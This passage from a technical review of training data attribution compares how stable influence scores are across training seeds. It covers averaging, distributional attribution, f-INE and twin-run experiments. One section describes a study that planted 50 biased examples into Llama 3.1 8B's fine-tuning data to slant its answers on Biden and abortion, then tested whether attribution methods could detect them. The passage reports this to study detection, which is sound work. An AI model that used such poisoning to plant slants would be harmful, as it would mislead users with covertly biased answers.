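Much of the current concern about unstable scores comes from two early studies. Both are now mainly of historical interest, because they used small image classifiers and, in their main experiments, at most about a thousand training images.

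In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021), Karthikeyan K and Anders Søgaard varied the initialization, the data order and the batch size separately. They trained one classifier to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones on 1,000 MNIST images, and another to distinguish the letters A and B on about 800 images. For each of 200 test images, they scored every training image under four settings and averaged the agreement over the six pairs of settings. The table gives the Spearman correlation for the digits, followed by the overlap between the top 10% of images, which would be 10% by chance.

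| Method | New initialization | New order | New batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04; 19% | 0.05; 17% | 0.12; 27% |
| Influence functions | 0.01; 26% | 0.07; 33% | 0.01; 30% |
| TracIn at checkpoints | 0.83; 56% | 0.95; 79% | 0.94; 75% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.66; 59% | 0.77; 82% | 0.70; 76% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.87; 55% | 0.96; 71% | 0.95; 72% |

Influence functions had almost no rank correlation between runs, but their top lists overlapped two to three times as much as expected by chance. This could happen if the same images received extreme scores in every run but the signs of those scores changed between runs. K and Søgaard used the exact Hessian, and small changes in damping altered the scores a lot. Their results may therefore have little bearing on current methods such as EK-FAC, which use the Gauss-Newton matrix.

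Even leave-one-out effects hardly agreed between runs. For the letters, the overlap was between 10% and 13%, close to chance. The classifiers were at least 95% accurate, so removing one image probably made very little difference to the results on most test images.

Scores can also be repeatable without being useful. Representer point selection, which compares images by the activity in the network's last hidden layer, was among the most stable methods. But when K and Søgaard added mislabelled images with a hidden mark to the letter data, the method failed to identify them as the cause of the resulting errors, even when its scores were averaged over 20 models.

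Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, compared how much a training image's effect varies with the size of that effect. They used 150 training images of three kinds of digit and 500 from CIFAR-10. For each image, they trained a network ten times with the image in the training set and ten times without it, and used the last five checkpoints of each run. They then calculated a p-value for each pair of training and test images, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the training image had no average effect. The table shows the average p-values for a two-layer network.

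| Data | What varied | Leave-one-out | Influence functions | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Initialization | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.003 |
| Digits | Batch composition | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Initialization | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10 | Batch composition | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.236 |

At the usual significance threshold of p < 0.05, most effects were indistinguishable from random variation, except when the digit networks shared an initialization. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that initialization was the larger source of variation. They also warned against methods such as gradient cosine, whose scores can look far more certain than the real effects are. Few pairs had a stable effect, though some appeared in most of their experiments.

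More complex networks gave noisier results. For the digits, when only the batches varied, the average p-value for leave-one-out effects rose from 0.025 in the two-layer network to 0.370 in a three-layer one. It was 0.786 in a vision transformer with about as many trainable weights as the three-layer network.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these p-values. Nguyen and colleagues compared every model trained with an image to every model trained without it, even when their seeds differed, so the variation they measured includes ordinary differences between runs as well as differences in the image's effect. They also treated all 2,500 pairings of checkpoints as independent, although the checkpoints came from only 20 training runs. This makes weak effects look more significant than they are.

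In the digit experiments with varying initialization, no method's average scores correlated with the average leave-one-out effects. But for every method except gradient cosine, the spread of the scores did track the spread of the effects. An image whose influence scores vary widely from run to run is therefore likely to have an unstable effect as well.

### Domains across the PolyPythia runs

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, looked for similar patterns in language models trained with different seeds. They measured how far a training step moved the weights towards their final values $\theta_T$:

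$$\lVert\theta_T-\theta_t\rVert^2-\lVert\theta_T-\theta_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

They divided this contribution among the texts in the batch and estimated it from saved checkpoints. For each interval between checkpoints, they sampled 100 texts from each of 26 subject areas and recorded which areas were most common among the top and bottom 5% of contributions.

In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, texts on books and literature were relatively prominent among the top contributions early in training, while texts on science and computing became more prominent later. Nishida and colleagues also examined three PolyPythia runs at each of two smaller sizes, with runs that differed in both initialization and data order. The broad domain patterns repeated across seeds at each size, apart from one anomalous run, but differed between the two sizes. In the models with 410 million weights, science and computing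 texts made up a large share of the bottom 5% early in training and a smaller share later, whereas in the models with 160 million weights, their share grew during training.

The exception was the 410-million-weight run with seed 3, whose domain patterns were clearly different. Van der Wal and colleagues had already identified it as a failed run with sudden jumps in its loss. A repeat test should include each run's loss curve so readers can tell a failed run from normal variation between seeds. Anyone who excludes a failed run should say so, since developers can also get one in practice.

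Nishida and colleagues compared versions of the 160-million-weight model that differed only in initialization or only in data order. The patterns were very similar with different initializations and somewhat less so with different data orders. This is weak evidence that order matters more, because it comes mainly from one run that deviated from the others in the bottom 5%. Nguyen and colleagues found that initialization mattered more, but the two studies measured different quantities, which may also explain the contrast. Nishida and colleagues sampled texts from each run's own data stream, so a new order also changed which texts they scored at each stage.

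### Stable domains and unstable texts

Broad patterns can repeat across runs even when the scores of individual texts barely do. Suppose that literature texts score +1 on average and science texts −1, and that individual scores scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 5. If this scatter is independent between runs, literature will have the higher average in more than 99% of runs with 100 texts per domain. But with equal numbers of literature and science texts, individual texts' scores in two runs would have a correlation of only about 0.04.

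The PolyPythia results therefore don't show whether any single text has a stable score. They also concern movement towards one run's final weights rather than the effect on an answer. When Nishida and colleagues moved the endpoint from the weights at step 143,000 to those at step 120,000, the new rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.57 with the originals. With the weights at step 70,000, the average correlation was −0.17. When they scored texts by their effect on the loss in a chosen domain, the shift from literature to science did not appear consistently.

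Single-item scores are more stable in some settings. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, trained a small model on 5,000 artificial tasks to make predictions from tables. Across different seeds and checkpoints, the average Spearman correlation was 0.85 for influence functions, 0.80 for TracIn and 0.78 for TRAK. Grouping tasks by how they were generated raised these only slightly, to 0.91, 0.84 and 0.84. However, the model trained on each task about 24 times on average, whereas a language model may train on an essay only once. Checkpoints from the same run are also likely to agree more than separate runs do.

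### Two causes of disagreement

Scores can differ between runs because the text really had a different effect in each, or because the attribution method made different errors. For run $r$,

$$\text{score}_r = \text{effect}_r + \text{error}_r$$

A repeat test measures the variation in the score and cannot separate the two terms. That takes two further experiments.

1. Keep one trained model and its checkpoints, and compute the score again with new random choices in the method, such as another random projection or another sample of texts for estimating the curvature. The text's effect in that run is fixed, so any change in the score is estimation noise.

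2. Retrain at least two of the runs without the text, with the same seed and order as before, and compare the measured effects with the scores.

The second experiment is necessary because a method can give the same wrong score every time. Suppose that an essay scores +0.012 in run 1 and −0.006 in run 2. These made-up results would point to different causes:

| Cause | Scores from repeating the calculation on run 1 | Measured effect in run 1 | Measured effect in run 2 |
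|---|---|---|---|
| The effect differs between runs | +0.011 to +0.013 | +0.011 | −0.005 |
| The method is noisy | −0.010 to +0.020 | +0.003 | +0.003 |
| The method makes a consistent error in each run | +0.011 to +0.013 | +0.003 | +0.003 |

Noise within a single run can be large enough to change a conclusion. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tested whether gradient-based scores could separate a model's own outputs, used as training data in reinforcement learning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, one seed gave a result of 0.624, apparently better than chance. With new outputs from the same checkpoint, the result fell to 0.526, indistinguishable from chance. Anyone comparing only one result per seed could have mistaken this noise for a difference between seeds.

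In Lee and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, real differences between runs are the more likely explanation, because within short stretches of a run the replay scores predicted the results of retraining well. But those retraining tests removed many blocks at a time, so they are only indirect evidence about single blocks.

Whether a difference in scores counts as noise also depends on what the scores are meant to measure. Vary and colleagues wanted to predict average outcomes over many runs, so they treated differences between scores from separately trained models as noise in the attribution method. For someone investigating one released model, some of those differences may reflect how the training text actually affected that model.

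The retrained model must share the original's seed and data order, because changing the seed can affect the model far more than one text does. Vary and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on random halves of a set of 50,000 examples. For a typical test question, the variance between seeds was 0.19 times the variance due to the choice of half. If the examples' effects simply add up, the choice of half produces a standard deviation about 112 times the typical effect of one example, so the standard deviation between seeds would be about 49 times that effect.

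## Estimating an effect that holds over many training runs

A text's score can vary from run to run and still have a stable average. The simplest way to estimate that average is to compute the score in several runs and take the mean. Mlodozeniec and colleagues compare the whole distribution of answers with and without the text in training. Panda and colleagues try to account for the variation between runs using the record of a single run.

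### Averaging the scores

Suppose a researcher trains eight models on the same data, each with a new initialization and data order, and computes the score of the rent essay in each. These are invented scores on the answer margin:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | +0.031 | −0.008 | +0.022 | +0.014 | −0.015 | +0.027 | +0.009 | +0.016 |

With $s_r$ for the score in run $r$ and $n$ for the number of runs, the mean, standard deviation and standard error are

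$$\bar s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_r s_r,\qquad \text{SD}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_r (s_r-\bar s)^2}{n-1}},\qquad \text{SE}=\frac{\text{SD}}{\sqrt n}$$

Here the mean is +0.012, the standard deviation 0.016 and the standard error 0.006. Six of the eight scores are positive.

The standard error measures how precisely the runs determine the mean. A 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about −0.002 to +0.026, so the eight runs don't quite establish that the average score is positive. The signs are even weaker evidence, because eight fair coin tosses would give at least six matching results 29% of the time. The standard deviation measures how much single runs differ. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the score in a ninth run should fall between about −0.03 and +0.05.

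Averaging over more runs reduces the random error in the mean score but not systematic error. If heavy damping halves every score, the mean over a thousand runs will also be half what it should be.

### Runs that share a base model

If all eight runs fine-tune the same pretrained model, their mean describes that base model only. Another base model may already know the essay's arguments, or lean more strongly to one side, and so respond differently. With $B$ base models and $R$ fine-tuning runs on each, the standard error of the overall mean is

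$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{B}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{BR}}$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation between base models and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation between runs on the same one. Suppose $\sigma_b$ is 0.013 and $\sigma_w$ is 0.016, as in the example.

| Base models | Runs on each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.013 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.007 |

Eight base models with one run each give a much better estimate than a thousand runs on one base model. With a single base model, the researcher cannot estimate $\sigma_b$, so the results only support a claim about fine-tuning that model.

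### A test of averaged scores

In an expanded version of their paper, Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested whether averaging influence scores over training seeds makes them more useful. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, used influence functions to pick the 5,000 training images whose removal should lower the validation loss most, and retrained without them. They either picked the images for each seed from that seed's model alone, or averaged the scores over ten seeds and removed the same images for every seed. Both approaches improved test accuracy, but the mean improvement was larger with averaged scores.

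This is surprising because each retrained model used one of the original seeds, so one might expect scores from the original model with that seed to predict the result better. Mlodozeniec and colleagues explain that even with the same seed, retraining can produce weights too far from the original ones for influence functions to predict the result. The test concerned a tenth of the training data at once, so it is only indirect evidence about single items.

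### The distribution of answers

Distributional training data attribution treats training as a random draw from all the models that a training procedure could produce. Let $\mu_D$ be the distribution of final weights over initializations and data orders when the training data is $D$, and let $m_\#\mu_D$ be the resulting distribution of the answer margin. The influence of a text $z$ is then

$$\text{DistInf}(z)=\Delta\left(m_\#\mu_D \,\Vert\, m_\#\mu_{D\setminus z}\right)$$

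where $\Delta$ is the chosen measure of difference, such as the difference in means, the change in variance or the Wasserstein distance.

Suppose the text is the transcript of a debate on rent caps, and chance decides early in training which speaker's arguments the model picks up. These margins, which are invented and again exaggerated, are for six runs with the transcript and six without it.

| Training data | Margins, from lowest to highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
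|---|---|---|---|
| Without the transcript | −0.10, −0.05, 0.00, 0.00, +0.05, +0.10 | 0 | 0.07 |
| With the transcript | −0.90, −0.80, −0.70, +0.70, +0.80, +0.90 | 0 | 0.88 |

The average effect is zero, but the transcript splits the models into two groups. If "Yes" and "No" are the only answers, half of the models now give "Yes" a probability of about 69% and the other half about 31%. For equal numbers of runs, the Wasserstein distance is the root mean square of the differences between margins paired in order of size. Here it is 0.75.

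The distance has no sign, so it doesn't show which way the answers moved. It is also almost never zero, because two small sets of runs differ by chance even when they use the same data. A researcher should compare it with the distance between two sets of runs that both include the text.

To avoid retraining, Mlodozeniec and colleagues train several models with the text and estimate what each would have been without it. If run $r$ has margin $m_r$ and the text's score in that run is $s_r$, the estimated margin without the text is $m_r-s_r$. The researcher then compares the measured margins with the estimated ones. This method needs the same runs and scores as averaging.

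So the estimated standard deviation of the margins can change by no more than the standard deviation of the scores. For the essay with the eight scores above, the change is at most 0.016. A text that splits models as the transcript does should have large positive scores in some runs and large negative scores in others. But the scores may miss the split, because once a model has settled on "Yes", a small change in the transcript's weight might hardly change its margin, even though the margin would have been different if the model had never been trained on the transcript.

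The scores must also be the right size, because the method subtracts them from the margins. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that EK-FAC scores produced plausible distributions only after rescaling. They chose the scale by testing how well the approximate inverse inverted the true Hessian, a check that requires no retraining.

### Influence functions without convexity

Mlodozeniec and colleagues derive the influence formula from unrolled differentiation, without assuming that the loss has a single lowest point. Let $r_t$ be the rate at which the weights at step $t$ change as the text's loss counts for less. Averaged over the possible batches, each step changes this rate as follows:

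$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta_t H_t)\,r_t+\eta_t\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

The first term carries forward the difference accumulated so far, and the second adds the text's own contribution. If there is a single weight and the gradient and curvature stay constant, $r_t$ approaches the gradient divided by the curvature, as the SOURCE sum does over a long segment.

The same happens in a network once its weights settle near a local minimum, a point where the loss is lower than anywhere nearby. The gradient and curvature stop changing, and $r_t$ approaches $H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$. Other runs may settle near other minima, each with its own limit. Subtracting each run's influence score from its margin therefore gives approximate draws from the distribution of margins for training without the text, even when the runs reach different minima.

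The proof has several conditions:

- Training draws every batch independently and continues indefinitely. The learning rate shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that the sum of all the learning rates is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite.
- The gradients and curvature vary smoothly and stay bounded, as do the weights and $r_t$.
- The run approaches a local minimum. At a saddle point, where the loss still falls in some direction, $r_t$ can grow without limit.
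- At the minimum, the text doesn't push the weights in any direction where the loss is flat. The other curvatures aren't arbitrarily close to zero, and training converges quickly enough.

The limit can also include a shift along the flat directions. This shift depends on the history of the run, and influence functions leave it out.

These conditions are much weaker than convexity, but language-model pretraining doesn't meet them. It ends after a fixed number of steps, often after a single pass through the data, and usually before the weights have converged. The result explains why influence functions can work in networks with many minima, but doesn't guarantee their accuracy for a particular language model.

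A second proof assumes instead that the final weights follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which weights with a lower loss are exponentially more likely. As this distribution concentrates on the weights with the lowest loss, the influence formula gives the best small shift for turning the distribution from training with the text into the one from training without it.

### Experiments on distributions

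Mlodozeniec and colleagues checked the first proof on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. Late in training, the changes predicted by influence functions and by unrolled differentiation had a correlation of about 0.9, and they agreed more closely at lower learning rates. The shift along flat directions had almost no effect on the network's output.

On the same data, they removed single examples and retrained, choosing the seeds for the original and retrained models independently. When they compared individual models, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero. When they averaged over seeds first, the correlation rose with the number of seeds and approached 0.9 with hundreds of them. A poor result in a leave-one-out test with a few seeds is therefore weak evidence against a method, because noise may have hidden the effect.

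They also ranked 20 random subsets of the data, each a tenth of the total, by their measured influence, using 50 retrained models per subset. The distance between two rankings is 0 if they are identical and averages 133 if they are random. The rankings by mean and by Wasserstein distance differed by 27 for the concrete data and 32 for handwritten digits, while the rankings by mean and by change in variance differed by 130 for concrete and 106 for digits. So for concrete, knowing which subsets moved the average would barely help predict which ones changed the spread.

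Changes in spread are also harder to predict. In these tests, only unrolled differentiation captured them, and every version of influence functions did poorly. Influence functions did better in a separate demonstration with digits, where they identified images whose removal reduced the variance, as retraining confirmed. None of these experiments used a language model.

### Influence as a statistical test

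f-INE, which Panda and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, defines influence by how easily one could tell models trained with a text from models trained without it. Suppose that someone sees a model's margin on the rent question and has to decide whether the essay was in its training data. A type I error means deciding that the essay was absent when it was present. A type II error means deciding that it was present when it was absent.

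A stricter decision rule makes one type of error rarer and the other more common. If $P$ is the distribution of margins with the essay and $Q$ the distribution without it, the trade-off curve $T(P,Q)$ gives the lowest possible type II error rate $\beta$ for each type I error rate $\alpha$. If the essay has no effect, the curve is $\beta=1-\alpha$, and no decision rule does better than guessing.

If both distributions are normal with the same standard deviation, a single number describes the whole curve:

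$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Panda and colleagues call $\mu$ the Gaussian influence. Its size equals the average effect divided by the standard deviation of the margin, and its sign gives the direction.

| Size of $\mu$ | Lowest type II error when the type I error is 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
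| 1 | 74% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 9% |

If an essay has an average effect of 0.012 and margins vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4, $\mu$ is 0.03. It would then be almost impossible to tell from one model's margin whether the essay was in the data. If training were more repeatable, $\mu$ would be larger even with the same average effect, so $\mu$ doesn't measure how far the answer moves.

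The trade-off curves of two texts can cross, and then neither text is clearly more influential. Panda and colleagues argue that this problem disappears in practice because training consists of many similar steps. If a text has an influence of $\mu$ at each of $k$ steps, its total influence is at most $\mu\sqrt{k}$, so 100 steps at 0.1 give at most 1. By an argument like the central limit theorem, the combined curve approaches the normal form. This requires that no single step dominates, which is doubtful for an essay that pretraining uses only once.

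### The single-run algorithm

Estimating $\mu$ directly would require hundreds of models with the text and hundreds without it. f-INE replaces them with measurements taken during training:

1. Train the model and an auxiliary model on the full data, from different initial weights.

2. After each pass through the data, take a random batch that includes the text and average the dot products between its gradients and the query's gradient. This gives one "with" value.

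3. Do the same for another random batch that leaves the text out. This gives one "without" value.

4. Compute the "with" value for the auxiliary model too, and subtract it from both values to remove trends common to the two training runs.

5. Choose a threshold. Count the share of "with" values above it as $\alpha$ and the share of "without" values below it as $\beta$, and convert them into $\mu$. Repeat this for every threshold and keep the $\mu$ of the largest size.

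Both models train on the text, so the "without" values come from a model that has already learned from it. They measure the effect of leaving the text out of a batch rather than out of the training data. The algorithm also assumes that variation between the steps of one run resembles variation between runs. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that successive steps aren't strictly independent. In the transcript example, a hundred measurements from a run that has settled on "Yes" could give no sign that half of the other runs settled on "No".

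Taking the largest $\mu$ makes the score sensitive to a few extreme values. Suppose there are 100 values of each kind, and 50 "with" values and 54 "without" values lie above a threshold. Then $\mu$ is 0.10. If the counts are 1 and 5 instead, $\mu$ is 0.68, even though the difference is still four values.

The subtraction in step 4 may cause a further problem. In the algorithm as Panda and colleagues print it, the auxiliary value comes from the same batch as the "with" value but from a different batch than the "without" value. Much of the batch's random variation then cancels in the first difference but not in the second. Suppose a text has no influence, all values have a standard deviation of 1, and the two models' values for the same batch have a correlation of 0.8. The differences then have standard deviations of 0.63 and 1.41, and a threshold of 1.41 gives a $\mu$ of about 1.2. The released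 software may handle this differently, but anyone using the method should first run it on texts known to be irrelevant.

### Results across seeds

Panda and colleagues trained a small network on part of MNIST and swapped the order of the first two images of the digit one. The table shows the score of one of these images when it came first and when it came second. Each method has its own scale, so scores can be compared only within a row. The last column gives the average Jaccard index between the sets of images that a method selected under different seeds, where 1 means identical sets.

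| Method | Score when first | Score when second | Consistency across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 8.65 | 3.42 | 0.567 |
| TracIn | 9.86 | 3.87 | 0.564 |
| TRAK | 6.04 | 3.52 | 0.736 |
| f-INE | 2.76 | 2.44 | 0.938 |

f-INE was by far the most consistent. Its score fell by 12% after the swap, while those of influence functions and TracIn fell by about 60%.

### Steering opinions in Llama 3.1 8B

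A second experiment is closer to the question of contested answers. Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights, on ordinary instructions plus 50 biased examples about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion. The biased replies answered the request but added criticism. One listed two of Biden's diplomatic initiatives, then suggested they were more about optics than change.

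They measured the effect with ten two-choice questions on each topic. Negative answers increased by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion, compared with those of a model trained on the clean data. The planted examples as a group clearly shifted the model's answers, although ten questions are a coarse measure.

They then tested whether they could use the scores to find the planted examples. They compared f-INE with LESS, a version of TracIn adapted to language models, which averages gradient similarities over checkpoints. For Biden, the top 20% of the f-INE ranking contained more than 60% of the planted examples, compared with 44% for LESS and an expected 20% for a random ranking. These are averages over three training runs, with 100 checkpoints from each. f-INE did worse with 60 or 80 checkpoints.

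f-INE scores also varied less between the three runs. For each training example, Panda and colleagues divided the standard deviation of its scores by the size of their mean, and the average of this ratio was 64% lower for f-INE than for LESS. However, the ratio depends on how far the scores are from zero. Scores of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 have a ratio of 2, and adding 1 to each reduces it to 0.18 without making them any more repeatable.

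One planted example was a story about Biden's childhood with only a hint of criticism. f-INE placed it in the top 10%, but LESS did not rank it among the most influential examples. The average similarities for batches with and without the story were close, but f-INE detected a long tail in one of the distributions, which according to the paper was the one for batches without the story. Unless the labels are swapped, the story can't have produced that tail, and its high score may be due more to the other examples in those batches.

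### Consistent scores and correct scores

Scores can be consistent across training runs and still be wrong. If a text's real effect differs between runs, accurate scores will differ too. When Panda and colleagues swapped the two images, the effect of the image they scored may have changed. Only retraining could show whether the steady f-INE score or the falling TracIn score was closer to the true effect.

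In Panda and colleagues' tests, methods that were more consistent across seeds were not always better at finding mislabelled data. They changed 20% of the labels in MNIST and checked how many of the wrong labels appeared near the top of each method's ranking. f-INE and TracIn differed by only 0.05% on average, although TracIn was the least consistent method across seeds. TRAK was more consistent than TracIn but did worse than f-INE by almost 14% on average. On CIFAR-10, f-INE again did about as well as TracIn, and it did better than TRAK and influence functions.

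Finding planted or mislabelled examples is some evidence that a method responds to the right features of the data. But the biased instructions came in groups of 50 that shared a slant, and Panda and colleagues did not retrain the model with any single instruction removed. So their results don't show that a high score for one instruction means it changed the model's answer by a measurable amount.

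### Choosing a method

Averaging is the best choice for someone who wants to know whether one essay tends to make models favour rent caps. The result is in units of the answer margin, and its standard error is easy to interpret. If the budget covers eight runs and several base models are available, spreading the runs across those models is better than using one base model eight times.

Distributional attribution can reuse the same runs to estimate whether a text makes models less predictable, but it needs more of them. For normally distributed margins, the uncertainty in an estimated standard deviation is about 27% of its value with eight runs and 10% with fifty. The scores should come from unrolled differentiation where possible, because influence functions predicted changes in spread poorly.

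f-INE suits a different task, which is searching thousands of fine-tuning examples for a few that deserve a closer look, when the budget covers little more than one training run. A researcher can then retrain without the top candidates. For one known essay and one finished model, f-INE can't replace the missing runs, and the researcher should report an ordinary influence score as an estimate for that model alone.

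## Training twin models with and without the text

The most direct way to measure a text's effect is to train two models whose training data differs only in that text. The twin runs start from the same initial weights and use the same batches in the same order, except that one row of one batch holds the text in one run and something else in the other. The difference between the two models' answers is the text's effect for that pair of runs, and measuring it requires no gradients or approximation. Each pair provides only one measurement, so estimating the average effect requires many pairs.

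*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) similarly defines a model's memory of a text as how much better the model predicts the text after training on it than it would have without that training. Some earlier researchers estimated how well models predict a text they weren't trained on by training many models on different subsets of the data. That method measures memory for a type of model, whereas twin runs measure it for one particular model.

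### The procedure

For the essay on rent caps, the measurement has four steps.

1. Choose a seed that fixes both the initialization and the data order, and train the model up to the step that uses the essay. Save the weights, the optimiser's running averages and the state of the random number generator.

2. Continue from that saved state twice, once with the essay in its row and once with a replacement. Keep every later batch the same.

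3. Compute the answer margin in both runs at several checkpoints chosen in advance, averaging over the balanced prompts. Subtract one margin from the other at each checkpoint.

4. Repeat with other seeds.

The twins share all training before the step that includes the essay, so the developer runs that part only once. If the essay comes halfway through training, a pair takes as much compute as one and a half runs. Training must also be deterministic, which the developer can confirm by repeating one twin's run exactly and checking that it produces the same model.

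Several checkpoints are necessary because a text's effect can fade or change sign as training continues. The last checkpoint shows the effect on the finished model, and the earlier ones show whether the model ever learned anything from the text.

### What to put in the text's place

A developer who removes an essay can leave its row empty. If the training program averages the loss over the batch, the other texts in the batch then count slightly more. Filling the row with another text avoids this, but the result is the essay's effect relative to that text. If the replacement is an essay against rent caps, the difference between the two models' answers combines the effects of both essays. The content of a neutral replacement, such as an article of the same length and similar style about bird migration, is unlikely to push the answer either way.

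Even a neutral replacement can change the model's answer, because tiny disturbances early in training can make two runs diverge. Kwok and colleagues tested some disturbances that imitated an extra training step on an ordinary batch of data, which is much like replacing one text with another.

A second text in the same row helps separate the effect of the essay's content from this kind of disturbance. The table gives made-up margins for four runs with the same seed.

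| Text in the row | Margin | Difference from the article on birds |
|---|---|---|
| Article on bird migration | +0.10 | 0 |
| Article on glassmaking | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| Essay for rent caps | +0.17 | +0.07 |
| Essay against rent caps | +0.14 | +0.04 |

The margin was higher than with the article on birds by 0.07 with the essay for rent caps, 0.05 with the article on glassmaking, and 0.04 with the essay against rent caps. The two essays differ by only 0.03, less than the difference between the two neutral articles, so this run gives no evidence that the essay's argument mattered. Averaging over many seeds should mostly cancel out arbitrary disturbances and leave any effect of the argument.

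### One passage in 32 training runs

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, ran this kind of experiment with GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights. They trained 32 models from scratch, four for each of eight seeds, each on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text. The seed fixed the initialization and the data order. Each run took 9,536 steps, with batches of 256 rows of 1,024 tokens.

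For each seed, the four models were identical up to step 199, and Speck and Shepard confirmed this by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights. At step 200, when the learning rate reached its peak, one model trained on the original batch. For the other three, the researchers replaced one row with a fixed piece of text that contained a 194-token passage. There were three versions of the passage:

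- a true account of Jimmie Nicol, who stood in as the Beatles' drummer in 1964 and whose full name appears four times in the training data
- an invented account of a Beatles session pianist called Gizmo Harrington, whose full name never appears there
- random keyboard characters.

The researchers chose the two prose passages to change the batch's gradient by the same amount, to within 0.14%. Otherwise, one passage might have had a larger effect simply because it changed the weights more.

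To see what the models had learned, Speck and Shepard measured the loss on each prose passage for two models trained with the same seed, one on that passage and the other on the other prose passage. The table shows how much lower the loss was, on average, for the model trained on the passage, in nats (the unit of log-probability using natural logarithms).

| Passage | Gain at step 249 | Gain at the final step | p-value at the final step | Minimum detectable effect at the final step |
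|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented account | 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| True account | 0.044 | −0.009 | 0.71 | 0.079 |

For both passages, the models predicted the text better under all eight seeds about fifty steps after their only exposure to it. A gain of 0.039 nats makes each token about 4% more probable on average. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a gain for either passage.

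The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that an experiment would detect with a stated probability, here 80%. For the invented account, the early gain was 1.6 times the minimum detectable effect at the final step, so the experiment would probably have detected the gain if all of it had lasted, but could easily have missed a remaining quarter. For the true account, the early gain was 0.044, well below the final minimum detectable effect of 0.079, so the experiment could have missed the gain even if none of it had faded. The evidence for fading therefore comes mainly from the invented account.

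The experiment also shows why a second text matters. The unaltered twin kept the original batch, which differed from the other three models' batches by a whole row, not just the passage. At the final step, one group of models differed from their unaltered twins by 0.052 nats on a passage they had never seen, with the same sign under all eight seeds. Speck and Shepard attribute this difference to drift shared by the altered runs. A researcher who compared each model only with its unaltered twin could have mistaken this drift for an effect of the passage.

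### Movement in the weights and change in behaviour

By the end of training, the altered models' weights were far from those of their unaltered twins. The average distance was 44.1% of the distance between two unaltered models with different seeds. It was about the same for all three passages, including the random characters, so it did not reflect the passage's content.

The distance also grew while the gain on the passage faded. For the invented account, the distance rose from 1.4 at step 249 to 219.7 at step 5,049 and 236.9 at the end, so most of the separation happened in the first half of training. Schioppa and colleagues had found that weights diverged exponentially in their experiments, but Kwok and colleagues found no exponential growth.

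Speck and Shepard compared this movement with the interpolation loss barrier, a measure of how far apart two models are on the loss surface. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights of two finished models, the weights on the straight line between them are

$$\theta(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_A+\alpha\,\theta_B, \qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss at $\theta(\alpha)$ exceeds a straight line between the two models' losses. It is close to zero if both models lie in the same low-loss region. Speck and Shepard estimated it from 21 evenly spaced values of $\alpha$, using text that no model had trained on.

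The average barrier between an altered model and its twin was 0.148, which is 3.0% of the 4.93 average between unaltered models with different seeds. So replacing one row moved the weights far but left the model in much the same region of the loss surface.

The gap between 44.1% and 3.0% is only a rough guide. Two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, which adds to the distance between models with different seeds. The loss at the midpoint between such models is also very high, so the barrier has limited room to grow. Still, the result is a good reason not to measure influence by distance in the weights.

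Before training any of the 32 models, Speck and Shepard registered one main comparison, whether the two prose passages produced different barriers. The difference was 0.007 (p = 0.51), and the minimum detectable effect was 0.032. They added the measurements of loss on the passages later, so those results are exploratory.

### What the experiment leaves open

Speck and Shepard used one pair of prose passages, one exposure and one small model. They inserted the passages about 2% of the way through training, so the effect could fade over more than 9,000 remaining steps. A passage inserted later might have a stronger effect.

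Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, found evidence that a model's memory of a text depends on when the text appears in training. They inserted passages, biographies and test questions, many of them repeatedly, at different stages of training models with about a billion weights. The finished model had not memorised the insertions when they all came in the first quarter of training. It had memorised more when they all came in the last quarter than when they were spread over the whole run.

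Speck and Shepard measured how well a model predicted a passage's wording, not the opinions it gave, and a passage can affect the two differently. Wei and colleagues inserted questions from WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, into the training data in one format and then tested the models in another. The models did worse on the questions they had seen than on new ones. In another experiment, models trained on several paraphrases of a biography could answer questions about the person. A model might therefore predict an essay's wording poorly even though the essay affected its stance, or predict the wording well with no change in stance.

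### How many pairs an experiment needs

Suppose that the rent essay raises the answer margin by 0.05 on average, and that the margin has a standard deviation of 0.3 between training runs. If the runs with and without the essay use unrelated seeds, the number of runs in each group is

$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

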